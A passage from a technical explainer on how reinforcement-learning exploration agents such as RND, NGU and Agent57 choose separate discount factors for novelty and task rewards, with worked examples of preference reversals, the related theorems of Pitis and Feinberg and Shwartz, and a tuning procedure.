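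An episode of *Montezuma's Revenge* can last 4,500 steps. With γ_I = 0.99, the factor 1/γ_I^4500 is about 10^19, and Forbes and colleagues observed rewards of that size in training. The agent quickly learned to stand still at every step and never scored a point. The method had worked in small test worlds, where the longest episode was 640 steps and the largest factor was about 600. With γ_I = 0.999, the factor for 4,500 steps would be only about 90. Designers who plan to offset novelty reward later should calculate this factor before choosing a low γ_I.

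Forbes and colleagues' own method avoids the repayment. It compares each action's estimated value for the task with the policy's average, and changes the bonus only where the bonus would otherwise reverse the result of that comparison. This requires separate value estimates for the two rewards, so two heads are useful even when the discounts are equal. Over 20 runs, one version scored significantly higher than ordinary RND (p = 0.038). A variant with half the usual curiosity weight learned faster than the others, and they noted that the RND paper did not test other values of that weight. The standard discounts may therefore be tuned to a curiosity weight that is too high.

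Another way to restrain curiosity is to limit the total intrinsic reward. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an agent with four simulated needs, each between 0 and 1, which grow over time until certain events relieve them. The needs are combined into one number, called the drive, and the intrinsic reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls. Rises in the drive subtract from the total, so it stays within fixed limits for any discount up to and including 1. With four needs starting at 0.5 and weights of 1, the agent can collect at most 1, whereas a steady novelty bonus of 0.1 per step adds up to a discounted total of 10 at γ_I = 0.99 and 100 at 0.999. A bounded reward removes the incentive to keep collecting for longer, but it doesn't prevent shortcuts. An agent that could reset all its needs to zero would receive the full amount in a single step.

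### Discounts in language-model training

A language model that learns by reinforcement usually receives its reward once, after it has written a complete answer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* uses a discount in this setting to make answers shorter. The reward is

R = γ^K · r_correct + r_format

where K is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model spends on reasoning. A correct answer is worth less the longer the reasoning.

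Leaving the formatting reward undiscounted reverses RND's arrangement, but the discount here serves as a small penalty per token, and the researchers saw no reason to penalize the model for formatting its answer properly. When they discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, partly because the model sometimes left out required formatting tags. They noted that VERL, a widely used training library, discounts both rewards, so anyone copying the scheme in VERL has to change that.

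When the discount applied only to reasoning, one model's answers to the same problems shrank from 218 tokens to 170, and its accuracy stayed at 91.1 per cent. These figures are averages over three training runs with ten evaluations each. To choose γ, the researchers repeatedly halved the search range to find the lowest value that didn't reduce accuracy in training.

Novelty bonuses for language models tend not to require a choice of γ_I. *ExTra* (2026) gives each response a single bonus equal to 1 minus its similarity to the closest earlier response, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a bonus of 0.1. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) also adds an exploration bonus, for mathematical and other reasoning. Both add the bonus only after scoring each response's correctness relative to other responses to the same prompt, because adding it earlier would distort that score. RND keeps separate advantages for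 a similar reason. For a designer in this field, choosing which responses get the bonus matters more than any discount on novelty. *ExTra* gives it only to correct responses, while *Navigate the Unknown* gives it only to incorrect ones.

### A procedure for a new task

The starting value for γ_E depends on the distance between task rewards. If they are typically up to 500 steps apart, the effective horizon should be at least 500 steps, so γ_E should be at least 0.998. For the novelty reward, a discount factor of 0.99 is a sensible first value, with RND's coefficients of 2 for the task reward and 1 for the novelty reward. The five settings below separate the effect of each horizon from the effect of reward weight.

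| Setting | γ_E | γ_I | Coefficients (task, novelty) | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2, 1 | Baseline |
| B | 0.999 | 0.99 | 2, 1 | Does a longer horizon for points help? |
| C | 0.99 | 0.99 | 5, 1 | Would more weight on points do the same? |
| D | 0.999 | 0.999 | 2, 1 | Does a longer horizon for novelty change the result? |
| E | 0.999 | 0.999 | 2, adjusted | Does it still do so at the balance used in B? |

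The designer should compare A with B first, because γ_E had the largest effect in RND's experiments and the agent must be able to learn the task before γ_I can affect the score. If B beats both A and C, the longer horizon is probably responsible. For E, the designer adjusts the novelty coefficient until the ratio of intrinsic to extrinsic advantages matches the ratio in B. If D scores worse than B but E doesn't, the changed ratio caused D's lower score. If neither D nor E differs from B, one discount factor is enough for both rewards. Repeating the best setting with half the novelty coefficient is also worthwhile, given what Forbes and colleagues found.

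A designer who wants the shortest practical horizon for intrinsic rewards can use the search rule from the language-model work, lowering γ_I until the score or the number of places visited begins to fall and keeping the last value before the drop. Agent57 instead uses a bandit algorithm to choose the horizon during training.

Five runs per setting are enough to screen out poor candidates, but not to settle a close comparison. By the usual formula for comparing two averages, five runs per setting give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation between runs. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation with the same reliability takes 17 runs per setting. The two settings that matter most should therefore get about 20 runs each, with new seeds, because the winner's screening scores probably overstate its performance. Plotting every run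 as well as the average helps, because on a game like *Montezuma's Revenge* the runs may form two clusters with the average between them.

This takes a lot of compute time. A run took Forbes and colleagues about 30 hours, so 20 runs of one setting take about 600 hours. CleanRL's *Random Network Distillation (RND)* reports about 250 hours for its single run. Screening on a smaller task with rewards at known distances takes less time.

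The log should include the score, the number of rooms or other places visited, and the length of each episode. CleanRL's version also records the total novelty reward per episode and the predictor's error, which show whether the bonus has faded too early. To compare discount factors, the designer also needs the average bonus after normalisation, the typical size of each stream's advantages before they are combined, and the error of each value head.

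*TABX* measures value error by playing 128 times from the same state under the current policy and comparing the average return with the predicted value. For RND, the intrinsic return must continue past game over, unlike the extrinsic return, and the predictor network must stay frozen so that the bonus doesn't fade during the test. Each run must last about three times the effective horizon, or about 3,000 steps at γ = 0.999.

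## How different discounts change what the agent prefers

An agent with one discount factor weighs points against novelty the same way however far away the two rewards are. If points have a higher discount factor than novelty, they count for more relative to novelty when both rewards are further away. The agent can therefore set out for distant points and then turn aside for novelty on the way, even though it has learned nothing new. Acting greedily is also no longer guaranteed to lead to the best policy.

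### How the balance shifts with distance

Discounting multiplies a task reward k steps away by γ_E^k and a novelty reward at the same distance by γ_I^k. The weight of points relative to novelty is therefore proportional to

(γ_E / γ_I)^k

With γ_E = 0.999 and γ_I = 0.99, this ratio doubles about every 77 steps, or five seconds of Atari play.

| Delay in steps | Weight of a point | Weight of a unit of novelty | Ratio |
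| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 0.61 | 0.0066 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 8,500 |

RND multiplies points by 2 and novelty by 1, which doubles the values in the last column. These coefficients alone set the balance only for immediate rewards, because the discounts also affect later ones. When both rewards are 100 steps away, one point is worth almost five units of novelty. The balance shifts more slowly when the two discounts are closer to 1. With discounts of 0.9999 and 0.999, the ratio takes about 770 steps to double.

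### A preference that reverses

Suppose the agent is approaching a fork. One branch leads to an intrinsic reward of 3 after T steps, and the other leads to an extrinsic reward of 2 after T + 50 steps. The two rewards have equal coefficients.

| Steps to the novelty (T) | Value of the novelty, 3 × 0.99^T | Value of the points, 2 × 0.999^(T+50) | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.40 | 1.56 | Points |
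| 100 | 1.10 | 1.72 | Points |
| 50 | 1.82 | 1.81 | Novelty, barely |
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.90 | Novelty |

From a distance the agent prefers the points, but about 50 steps before the novelty it starts to prefer the novelty. It therefore gets the points if it has to commit to a branch early, and takes the novelty if it can still choose late. With RND's coefficients, the novelty would have to be worth 6 to cause the same reversal.

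A single discount can't produce this change in preference, because the ratio of the points' value to the novelty's value would be 2γ^50/3 at every T. That ratio is 0.63 for γ = 0.999 and 0.40 for γ = 0.99, so the agent would always prefer the novelty in both cases.

People show similar reversals. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) cites laboratory findings that people prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks, yet prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years. It also cites the economist Robert Strotz's 1955 result that only discounting by a constant factor per step keeps preferences consistent over time. RND discounts each reward stream by a constant factor, but because the two factors differ, the sum of the streams isn't discounted by a constant factor.

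An agent with such preferences can gain by restricting its own later choices. At T = 200, its expected return is 0.40 if it will later take the novelty, and 1.56 if something closes off that branch. Training could reinforce an early action that closes it off, even if the action itself lowers the return by up to 1.16. Gan and colleagues describe an agent that is very short-sighted at the first step (γ = 0.1) and more far-sighted afterwards (γ = 0.8). At the first step it picks an option that is optimal under neither discount, because its later choices would reduce the value of the option it would otherwise prefer.

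### Where Agent57's proof needs a shared discount

The proof by Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues that Agent57's two networks can replace a single one concerns value iteration, a procedure that alternates between picking the best-looking actions and updating the values by one step. In each round, the agent takes π to be the policy that always picks the action with the highest Q_e + βQ_i, and then updates both values under π. The new Q_e plus β times the new Q_i equals

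(e + βi) + γP(Q_e + βQ_i)  **(both updates share one γ)**

The marked line is one step of ordinary value iteration for the reward e + βi. It uses only the sum of the old values, so how that sum is split between the two networks doesn't matter. Value iteration converges to the values of the best policy, so the sum does too.

With two discounts, the same addition gives

(e + βi) + P(γ_E·Q_e + βγ_I·Q_i)

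= (e + βi) + γ_E·P(Q_e + βQ_i) − β(γ_E − γ_I)·PQ_i

The last term depends on Q_i alone, so the update is no longer a step of value iteration for any fixed mixed reward. A steady novelty bonus of 1 per step has a value of 100 at γ_I = 0.99, so the last term has size 0.009 × 100 = 0.9 and cancels nine tenths of the bonus at every step.

If the policy stays fixed, the two updates still converge to the correct value of each reward stream, and the sum of these values is the correct value of that policy. But picking the actions with the highest sum is no longer guaranteed to improve the policy.

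### What the agent learns instead

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example of how badly it can go when rewards with different discounts are combined. At each step, an agent either plays, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. It values each plan by adding the discounted sum of its play rewards to the discounted sum of its work rewards.

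| Plan | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent's best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. The next day, it faces the same choice with the same preferences, so it plays again. It never starts work, which is the worst plan in the table.

The same thing can happen with RND's discounts. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are derived from the definitions, not from experiments. Suppose that at each step the agent can collect either 1 unit of extrinsic reward or 2 units of intrinsic reward, that neither ever runs out, and that the coefficients are equal. Always collecting intrinsic reward is worth 2/0.01 = 200, and always collecting extrinsic reward is worth 1/0.001 = 1,000. The best plan, worth about 1,034, is to collect intrinsic reward for 77 steps,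 until the relative weight of extrinsic reward has doubled, and extrinsic reward from then on. But if the agent restarts its discounting after those 77 steps, its best plan is to collect intrinsic reward for another 77.

**Greedy choice.** In this example, choosing novelty over points at any one step gains 2, loses 1 and changes nothing later, so Q_E + Q_I is always higher for novelty. An agent that picks the action with the highest sum therefore takes novelty forever. Changing the choice at any single step would not improve this policy, since taking points once at the start would lower its value from 200 to 199. But taking points at every step would be worth five times as much.

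Gan and colleagues study policies of this kind by treating each time step as a separate decision maker. A policy is a subgame perfect equilibrium if no decision maker can do better by changing only its own action. In their model each decision maker has one discount, which changes over time, so their proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't automatically cover an agent with two reward streams. They also show that computing such an equilibrium can be far harder than solving an ordinary problem with a constant discount.

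A greedy agent with two discounts may never settle on a policy. Suppose the discount is 0.99 for intrinsic reward and 0.999 for extrinsic reward. A room gives a steady novelty bonus of 0.002 per step, and leaving it gives 1 point and ends all further reward. If the agent expects to leave at the next step, staying for one more step is worth 0.002 + 0.999 = 1.001, which is more than the 1 point for leaving now, so it stays. If it expects to stay forever, staying is worth only 0.2, so it leaves. An agent that fully evaluates each policy before improving it would switch between the two indefinitely. With a single discount, this cycle can't arise, because staying one step longer is better only when staying forever is better too. Giving Agent57's two networks different discounts creates this risk.

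PPO is a policy-gradient method, so it adjusts the probabilities of actions in a direction meant to raise an objective. With two discounts, the expected sum of the two discounted returns from the start of play is still a well-defined objective. Its exact gradient combines the advantages at step t as γ_E^t·A_E + γ_I^t·A_I. The factors γ_E^t and γ_I^t appear because a choice made at step t is t steps away from the start. In the example, they make the effect of favouring novelty add up to 200 − 1,000 = −800 over all steps, so the exact gradient moves the agent towards points.

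The pseudocode of Burda and colleagues adds the two advantages without an outer discount. Each step then contributes 2 − 1 = +1, so the update moves the agent in the opposite direction, towards novelty.

Leaving out the outer discount is normal practice. Nota and Thomas (2019) examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular code library, including PPO, in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* All eight omitted this discount, and only one of their papers mentioned the omission. Nota and Thomas proved that for every discount below 1 there are tasks in which the resulting update is not the gradient of any function. They also built a task in which the update leads to the worst possible policy, as measured by either discounted or undiscounted return. Their proof covers the average update over complete episodes. PPO's objective for one fixed batch of data still has an ordinary gradient,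 so the result doesn't fully apply to PPO.

When both rewards share one discount, the omission gives later steps more influence but doesn't change the balance between the rewards at each step. When the discounts differ, it also removes the factor (γ_I/γ_E)^t, which should reduce the weight of the intrinsic reward relative to the extrinsic reward over time. The sum of two discounted returns is therefore an idealised description of what RND maximises.

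Whether the practical update is wrong depends on what the designer wants. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update without the outer discount as a biased approximation to maximising the undiscounted return. If the goal is to maximise undiscounted return, novelty is the right choice in the example, because it gives a reward of 2 per step instead of 1.

### Two theorems about combining discounts

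Pitis proved that the problem isn't specific to adding the two values. The proof concerns preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state and the policy the agent follows from there. A combined preference should meet four requirements.

| Axiom | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Expected utility | Preferences over random mixtures of prospects satisfy the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions: asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity |
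| 2. Dynamic consistency | The agent prefers "action a, then policy Π" to "action a, then policy Ω" exactly when it prefers Π to Ω from the states that a leads to |
| 3. Pareto indifference | If every individual preference is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combined preference |
| 4. Technical conditions | The combined preference exists for every valid set of individual preferences, and each individual preference can affect it |

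The theorem assumes three distinct policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two, and arbitrary individual preferences that satisfy axioms 1 and 2. Under these assumptions, no combined preference satisfies all four axioms.

The proof resembles the failed step in the Agent57 argument. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, axioms 1 and 3 force the combined value to be a weighted sum of the individual values, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, plus a constant. Axioms 1 and 2 force it to have a discount of its own, γ_Σ. Looking one step ahead, and measuring each future value relative to a third policy, the two requirements together give

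w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂ = γ_Σ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂)

Axiom 4 lets us choose policies for which V₁ is zero and V₂ isn't, so γ₂ must equal γ_Σ. Swapping the roles shows that γ₁ must equal γ_Σ too. γ₁ and γ₂ must therefore be equal, which contradicts the assumption that they are arbitrary.

Pitis notes that the result holds for ordinary constant discounts and that equal discounts avoid the problem. Because the theorem is about arbitrary preferences, it doesn't rule out a consistent combination in a particular game, such as one where points and novelty always lie in the same direction. In general, though, a consistent agent needs non-Markovian rewards, which depend on what has already happened as well as on the current state and action. In the work-and-play example, the agent must remember that it has already had its day of play.

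*Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1994) proved a related result almost three decades earlier. The paper studies infinite-horizon decision problems where the goal is to maximise a sum of discounted rewards, each with its own discount factor. Even with finitely many states and actions, there can be some ε > 0 for which no stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state), randomised or not, comes within ε of the optimum. Under weak conditions, there is an optimal policy that depends on the current state and the elapsed time. If the states and actions are finite, one such policy stops depending on time after some step N.

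In the example with a choice between 1 unit of points and 2 of novelty, no stationary policy is worth more than 1,000, but the plan that switches after 77 steps is worth 1,034.

Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, restates the theory and gives a formula for when the switch must have happened. For two rewards, it is the first step n at which

ε₁ > (γ_I/γ_E)^n · D

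Here ε₁ is the smallest loss of extrinsic return that one wrong action can cause, and D is the largest gap between the best and worst intrinsic return from any state. From that step on, every optimal action is also optimal for the slowest-discounted reward alone. In the example, ε₁ = 1 and D = 200, so the formula guarantees the switch by step 586, though it happens well before then.

In RND with a fixed bonus, a truly optimal agent would therefore seek novelty only during an initial period. After that, novelty could only break ties between actions that are equally good for the task.

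### Carrying the fading weight in the state

The remedy is to let the agent know how much time has passed. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, show that adding the step number to the state turns a problem with several discounts into an ordinary problem with one. In Carmon's version, the agent applies the larger discount to everything and shrinks the other reward itself as time passes. For RND's rewards, with curiosity weight β, the reward at step n becomes

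e_n + β·(γ_I/γ_E)^n · i_n

with γ_E as the only discount. Pitis reaches the same scheme from the axioms. The agent carries one factor per reward and multiplies it at each step by that reward's discount divided by the combined discount. If the combined discount is γ_E, the extrinsic factor stays at 1 and the agent has to store only one extra number. This number, y, starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.9 per cent per step. The policy and the value estimates both need y as an input.

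The theorem doesn't determine the combined discount. Pitis suggests the largest individual discount as one option, but treats the choice as a question of values that mathematics alone doesn't settle.

The extra input gives the agent more to learn. A table of values would need a separate entry for every state at every time step, so an RND episode of 4,500 decisions would require 4,500 copies of the table. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, build such time-indexed policies and values for tasks that change over time. In their test world, Q-learning with time included found the best routes, while ordinary Q-learning failed. A neural network needs only one more input, but it has to learn how the right action changes with y from the same amount of experience.

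For an exploration agent, losing curiosity is a bigger problem. After 1,000 steps, y is about 0.0001. If y resets at the start of each game, the agent explores for the first minute and then ignores novelty, although the undiscovered rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* may lie much further into the game. If y never resets, which would match RND's non-episodic novelty return, curiosity almost disappears after the first minute of training.

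Pitis recognises the general problem. Dynamic consistency gives the preferences of the first time step control over all later ones. One proposed compromise resets the factors every N steps. The other, called historical discounting, pulls each factor part of the way back to its starting value at every step. For RND's novelty factor the rule would be

y ← η·(γ_I/γ_E)·y + (1 − η)

where η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the agent is fully consistent and curiosity vanishes. At η = 0 the factor stays at 1, as in RND. In between, y settles at a constant level, about 0.53 for η = 0.99 and 0.10 for η = 0.999. In a version of the work-and-play example with gradually changing preferences, Pitis found that η = 0.9 gave the first time step a value of 3.105. The maximum was 3.200, and η = 0 gave 2.635. No comparable test on an Atari game backs a particular η for exploration.

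### Whether the inconsistency matters in practice

Despite the inconsistency, RND scored higher on *Montezuma's Revenge* than both versions with equal discounts. Those versions also balanced the rewards differently, so the inconsistency may still have hurt RND's score, but by less than the other differences improved it.

The agent in the examples keeps putting off the points because the novelty never runs out. A fading bonus probably helps. If the bonus were 2/√n on the nth visit instead of a steady 2, it would fall to 1 by the fourth visit and no longer exceed the one point per step. RND's bonus also shrinks as the predictor learns, though more slowly and less evenly. The reversal at the fork would become rarer too as the novelty there lost its value.

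A fading bonus also means that the theorems' assumptions don't hold for RND. The theorems cover rewards that depend only on the current state and action, whereas RND's bonus depends on everything the predictor has been trained on. Pitis notes that many popular exploration methods implicitly use non-Markovian rewards. So even equal discounts would not have guaranteed that RND finds the best policy.

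Other agents have also done well without meeting the conditions of their proofs. Agent57 trains its networks on compressed values, in which large numbers shrink roughly to their square roots. Combining two such values exactly requires undoing the compression, adding them and compressing the result, but Agent57 adds the compressed values directly. For two values of 10 with β = 1, this gives about 4.6 instead of 3.6, but Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that the choice made little difference to performance. Nota and Thomas observe that methods without the outer discount also remain effective, and that the reason is still unknown.

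The inconsistency is more likely to cause harm where the bonus doesn't fade or where a choice is hard to undo. The RND agent's play with dangerous objects isn't a clear case of reversal, because by then the agent usually had no points left that it could reliably earn. Average scores wouldn't reveal a reversal, since an agent that sets out for distant points and turns aside before reaching them gets the same score as one that never discovered them.

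Whether a designer should use two discounts depends mainly on the learning method. With PPO, they are a reasonable choice supported by some practical evidence, provided the designer treats the sum of discounted returns as a guide to behaviour, not as a quantity that training is sure to maximise. With Q-learning, using two discounts means that greedy choices are no longer proven to lead to the best policy, and the agent can switch endlessly between policies. NGU and Agent57 avoid both problems by using one discount within each policy.

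## Training many policies, each with its own curiosity weight and discount

NGU gives each of its 32 policies a single discount, with the shortest horizons for the most curious policies, which keeps part of the benefit of RND's low γ_I. NGU needed more than one policy anyway, because its novelty bonus never fades completely.

### A bonus that starts again in every episode

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues saw two drawbacks in a bonus that fades permanently, as RND's does. Once the bonus has faded, it no longer rewards the agent for returning to a familiar room, even if the room leads somewhere unexplored. Designers also have to match how fast the bonus fades to how fast the agent learns.

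NGU therefore pays mainly for novelty within the current episode. The agent keeps a memory of what it has seen since the episode began, and the bonus is larger the less the current screen resembles anything in that memory. At game over the agent empties the memory, so a familiar room pays again in the next episode. RND supplies a slower signal that multiplies this bonus:

i_t = b_t · min(max(α_t, 1), 5)

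Here b_t is the bonus for novelty within the episode. The factor α_t is the RND error, rescaled so that an average error gives 1 and each standard deviation above the average adds 1. A screen with an error two standard deviations above average triples the bonus, and the multiplier is capped at 5. As the predictor network learns, the factor falls to 1 and leaves b_t unchanged.

The within-episode bonus imitates the count-based 1/√n. NGU estimates the count from the ten most similar entries in memory:

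b_t = 1 / (√(K₁ + … + K₁₀) + 0.001), with K = ε/(d + ε)

where d is the squared distance to an entry divided by a running average of such distances. An identical entry has K = 1, so ten identical entries give a bonus of about 0.32. If all ten lie at the average distance, the bonus depends heavily on ε. The text of the paper sets ε to 0.001, which gives a bonus of about 10, while the list of settings has 0.0001, which gives about 30. Anyone who copies NGU's curiosity weights should check which ε the code uses, because the choice can change the effective weight threefold.

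NGU measures these distances between learned descriptions of the screens. A network learns the descriptions by predicting which action the agent took between one screen and the next, so training does little to make the descriptions include anything the agent can't influence. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step. With trained descriptions, the agent learned to follow each corridor as far as it could and then backtrack. With untrained descriptions, or with plain RND, it learned to avoid the walls, since touching them ended the episode, but it didn't explore the maze because moving back and forth between two squares was enough to produce new colours.

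On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the full agent scored 10,400 points with the RND factor and 3,000 without it. On *Pitfall!*, however, a single-policy version did better without it, scoring 15,200 points against 9,400. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggested three reasons: many rooms in *Pitfall!* look alike, the on-screen timer makes old places seem new, and RND agents tend to keep seeking out dangerous situations.

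### Why one policy has to ignore the bonus

Since the bonus returns in every episode, a policy trained on it remains partly driven by it. Switching the bonus off during testing doesn't remove its influence, because the learned values already include it. NGU therefore trains one policy with the curiosity weight β set to 0, so that it learns only from the game's rewards, alongside the curious policies. The scores reported for the full agent come from this exploitative policy.

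Results on *Pong* show the benefit of training a separate exploitative policy. Scores in this game range from −21 to 21, and the average human scores 14.6. NGU with a single policy, at β = 0.3, scored −9.4. The 32-policy version scored about the same (−8.4) when it received no task reward, so the curiosity bonus seems to have outweighed the task reward in the single-policy version. With 32 policies and the task reward, the policy with β = 0.3 still scored only −9.7, but the agent could now use the exploitative policy, which scored 19.6.

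Permanent curiosity doesn't always lower scores. The single curious policy scored higher than the full agent's exploitative policy on *Q\*bert*, by 684,700 points to 465,800, and on *Breakout*, by 864 to 533. In *Breakout*, a policy sees new screens only while it stays alive, so seeking them also teaches it to keep the ball in play.

Two policies, one trained with the curiosity reward and one without it, would be enough to make curiosity optional. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained more because these two may behave very differently, and they expected learning to be more efficient with a series of policies that change gradually from one to the other.

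### One network for the whole family

Each pair of a curiosity weight and a discount is called an arm, a term from the bandit algorithms that Agent57 later used. NGU trains one network for all 32 arms, Q(x, a, i), which receives the arm's number i as an extra input and predicts the value of each action for that arm. The arm's number is encoded as a list of 32 numbers, with a 1 in the current arm's position and 0 everywhere else.

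The network also receives the previous action and the last extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. The intrinsic reward is included because it depends on the episode's memory, which the screen doesn't show. For the same reason, NGU builds on R2D2, an earlier DeepMind agent whose recurrent network can carry information from one step to the next.

Training works as follows:

1. An actor plays with arm i, mostly choosing the action with the highest Q(x, a, i).
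2. It computes the bonus and stores the sum e_t + β_i·i_t together with γ_i.
3. The learner draws stored sequences and trains Q(x, a, i) on that sum, using γ_i as the only discount.

In simplified form, the training target is

e_t + β_i·i_t + γ_i · max Q(x′, a′, i)

The actual target combines several steps and corrects for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the policy in training.

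NGU's network predicts the sum of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, so both returns must end at game over. A curious NGU policy therefore loses more future reward by dying than an RND agent does, because the RND agent's intrinsic return continues into the next game.

According to the NGU paper, each of the 256 actors keeps one arm, whose number is the actor's number modulo N − 1. Taken literally, this rule never uses the last arm, so an implementer should use modulo N, which gives each of the 32 arms eight actors. The Agent57 paper instead describes each NGU actor as drawing an arm at random at the start of every episode. Over many episodes, both methods use the arms equally.

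Sharing one network lets the exploitative policy benefit from what the curious ones learn, even before the agent has scored a point. Sharing data between policies helped less. In standard NGU, each policy trains only on the episodes it played. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues took half of the training data from other policies, the score on *Montezuma's Revenge* rose from 10,400 to 12,000, but it fell from 8,400 to 5,100 on *Pitfall!* and from 100,000 to 58,800 on *Private Eye*. MEME, the successor to Agent57 described in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, trains the value functions of all policies in parallel on the data from all of them, and needs extra measures to keep this training stable.

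### The 32 pairs

With N policies numbered from 0 to N − 1, the curiosity weights are

β_i = β · σ(10 · (2i − (N − 2)) / (N − 2))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The first weight is exactly 0 and the last is exactly β. NGU uses N = 32 and β = 0.3. The curve puts most arms near one extreme or the other: arms 0 to 9 have weights below 0.01, and arms 21 to 31 have weights above 0.29.

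The discounts are

γ_i = 1 − exp( ((N − 1 − i)·log(1 − γ_max) + i·log(1 − γ_min)) / (N − 1) )

with γ_max = 0.997 and γ_min = 0.99. This spaces the values of 1 − γ evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each arm's effective horizon is about 4 per cent shorter than the one before.

| Arm | β_i | γ_i | Effective horizon in steps | Value of a steady bonus, β_i/(1 − γ_i) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9970 | 333 | 0 |
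| 10 | 0.010 | 0.9956 | 226 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 0.150 | 0.9946 | 186 | 27.9 |
| 19 | 0.281 | 0.9937 | 159 | 44.7 |
| 25 | 0.300 | 0.9921 | 126 | 37.8 |
| 31 | 0.300 | 0.9900 | 100 | 30.0 |

The last column shows the discounted value of a bonus of 1 at every step forever. This value peaks at arm 19 and is a third lower at arm 31, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues call the most exploratory. It falls because the horizon shrinks by 37 per cent between the two arms, while the curiosity weight rises by only 7 per cent.

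Suppose the agent can either take some points that end the episode or keep collecting a bonus of 1 per step. On arm 19 it takes the points only if there are at least 45 of them, while on arm 31 it takes them if there are at least 30, so it gives up more for novelty on arm 19. But arm 31 gives novelty the greatest weight when points and novelty are equally far away, and it also values short runs of novelty slightly more. A bonus of 1 for the next 20 steps is worth 5.5 on arm 31 and 5.3 on arm 19. The arm number is therefore only a rough guide to how much an agent will give up for novelty. If the average bonus is larger than 1, the values in the last column grow in proportion and the peak stays on the same arm.

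Within an arm, a unit of novelty is always worth β_i times as much as a point at the same distance, so an agent can't reverse its preference just by getting closer to the rewards, as it can with two discounts. For example, suppose one branch of a fork leads to a novelty reward of 5 after T steps and the other to 2 points after T + 50 steps. On arm 31, the novelty is worth 1.50·γ^T and the points 1.21·γ^T, so the agent prefers the novelty at every T. On arm 19, the values are 1.40·γ^T and 1.46·γ^T, so it always prefers the points. The agent keeps the same arm for a whole episode, but it can still change course if the bonus itself changes, for instance because the episode's memory has filled with similar screens.

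NGU explored beyond its immediate surroundings despite a short horizon for novelty. On *Pitfall!*, it learned to visit an average of 46 rooms per episode and crossed 14 of them before it earned its first points.

### Testing the number of policies and the curiosity weight

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues varied the number of policies and the largest curiosity weight on eight games, with three runs per setting. The table shows four of the games.

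| Setting | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall!* | *Private Eye* | *Pong* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N = 1, β = 0.3 | 8,700 | 9,400 | 60,600 | −9.4 |
| N = 2, β = 0.3 | 11,100 | −1.6 | 40,600 | 20.6 |
| N = 8, β = 0.3 | 7,800 | −1.9 | 38,500 | 20.0 |
| N = 16, β = 0.3 | 9,500 | 5,000 | 52,000 | 17.2 |
| N = 32, β = 0.3 | 10,400 | 8,400 | 100,000 | 19.6 |
| N = 32, β = 0.2 | 6,900 | 3,300 | 40,600 | 20.3 |
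| N = 32, β = 0.5 | 11,300 | 1,300 | 44,500 | 16.8 |
| Average human | 4,800 | 6,500 | 69,600 | 14.6 |

The clearest result is that adding a single exploitative policy fixes *Pong*. The case for 32 policies instead of two is weaker, because it depends on *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*, where a single policy beat the families of 2, 8 and 16. On *Private Eye*, the difference between 40,600 and 100,000 points also amounts to finding only two more rewards, since nearly all of the score beyond about 40,000 comes from two rewards of around 30,000 each.

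The results for 32 policies and β = 0.3 also benefited from selection, because Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues picked the combination that beat the human average on the most of these eight games. It was the only one to beat it on all eight. On three further games, β = 0.2 did as well or better: 14,200 against 14,100 on *Gravitar*, 6,400 against 4,900 on *Solaris* and 2,300 against 1,700 on *Venture*. They also noted that the right weight depends on the size of the task's rewards, so 0.3 isn't a safe default for a task with different scoring.

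None of these experiments isolates the effect of the paired discounts. Changing N changes both the discounts and the curiosity weights. With N = 2, only the pairs (0, 0.997) and (0.3, 0.99) remain. With N = 1, the discount formula divides by zero, so it doesn't give the single policy's discount. The search over NGU's settings covered the curiosity weight, the number of policies, the sharing of data and how often the agent emptied its memory, but not γ. The search for Agent57 covered only two settings of its bandit algorithm.

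The argument for giving curious policies a short horizon therefore still depends on the difference between dense and sparse rewards, and neither paper tests it with a comparison. A designer could do so by keeping the 32 curiosity weights and training three versions: one with the paired discounts, one with 0.997 on every arm, and one with 0.99 on every arm. The version with 0.997 throughout would be the most informative, because it lengthens the horizon for novelty without changing the exploitative policy's discount.

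### When the curious policy plays better

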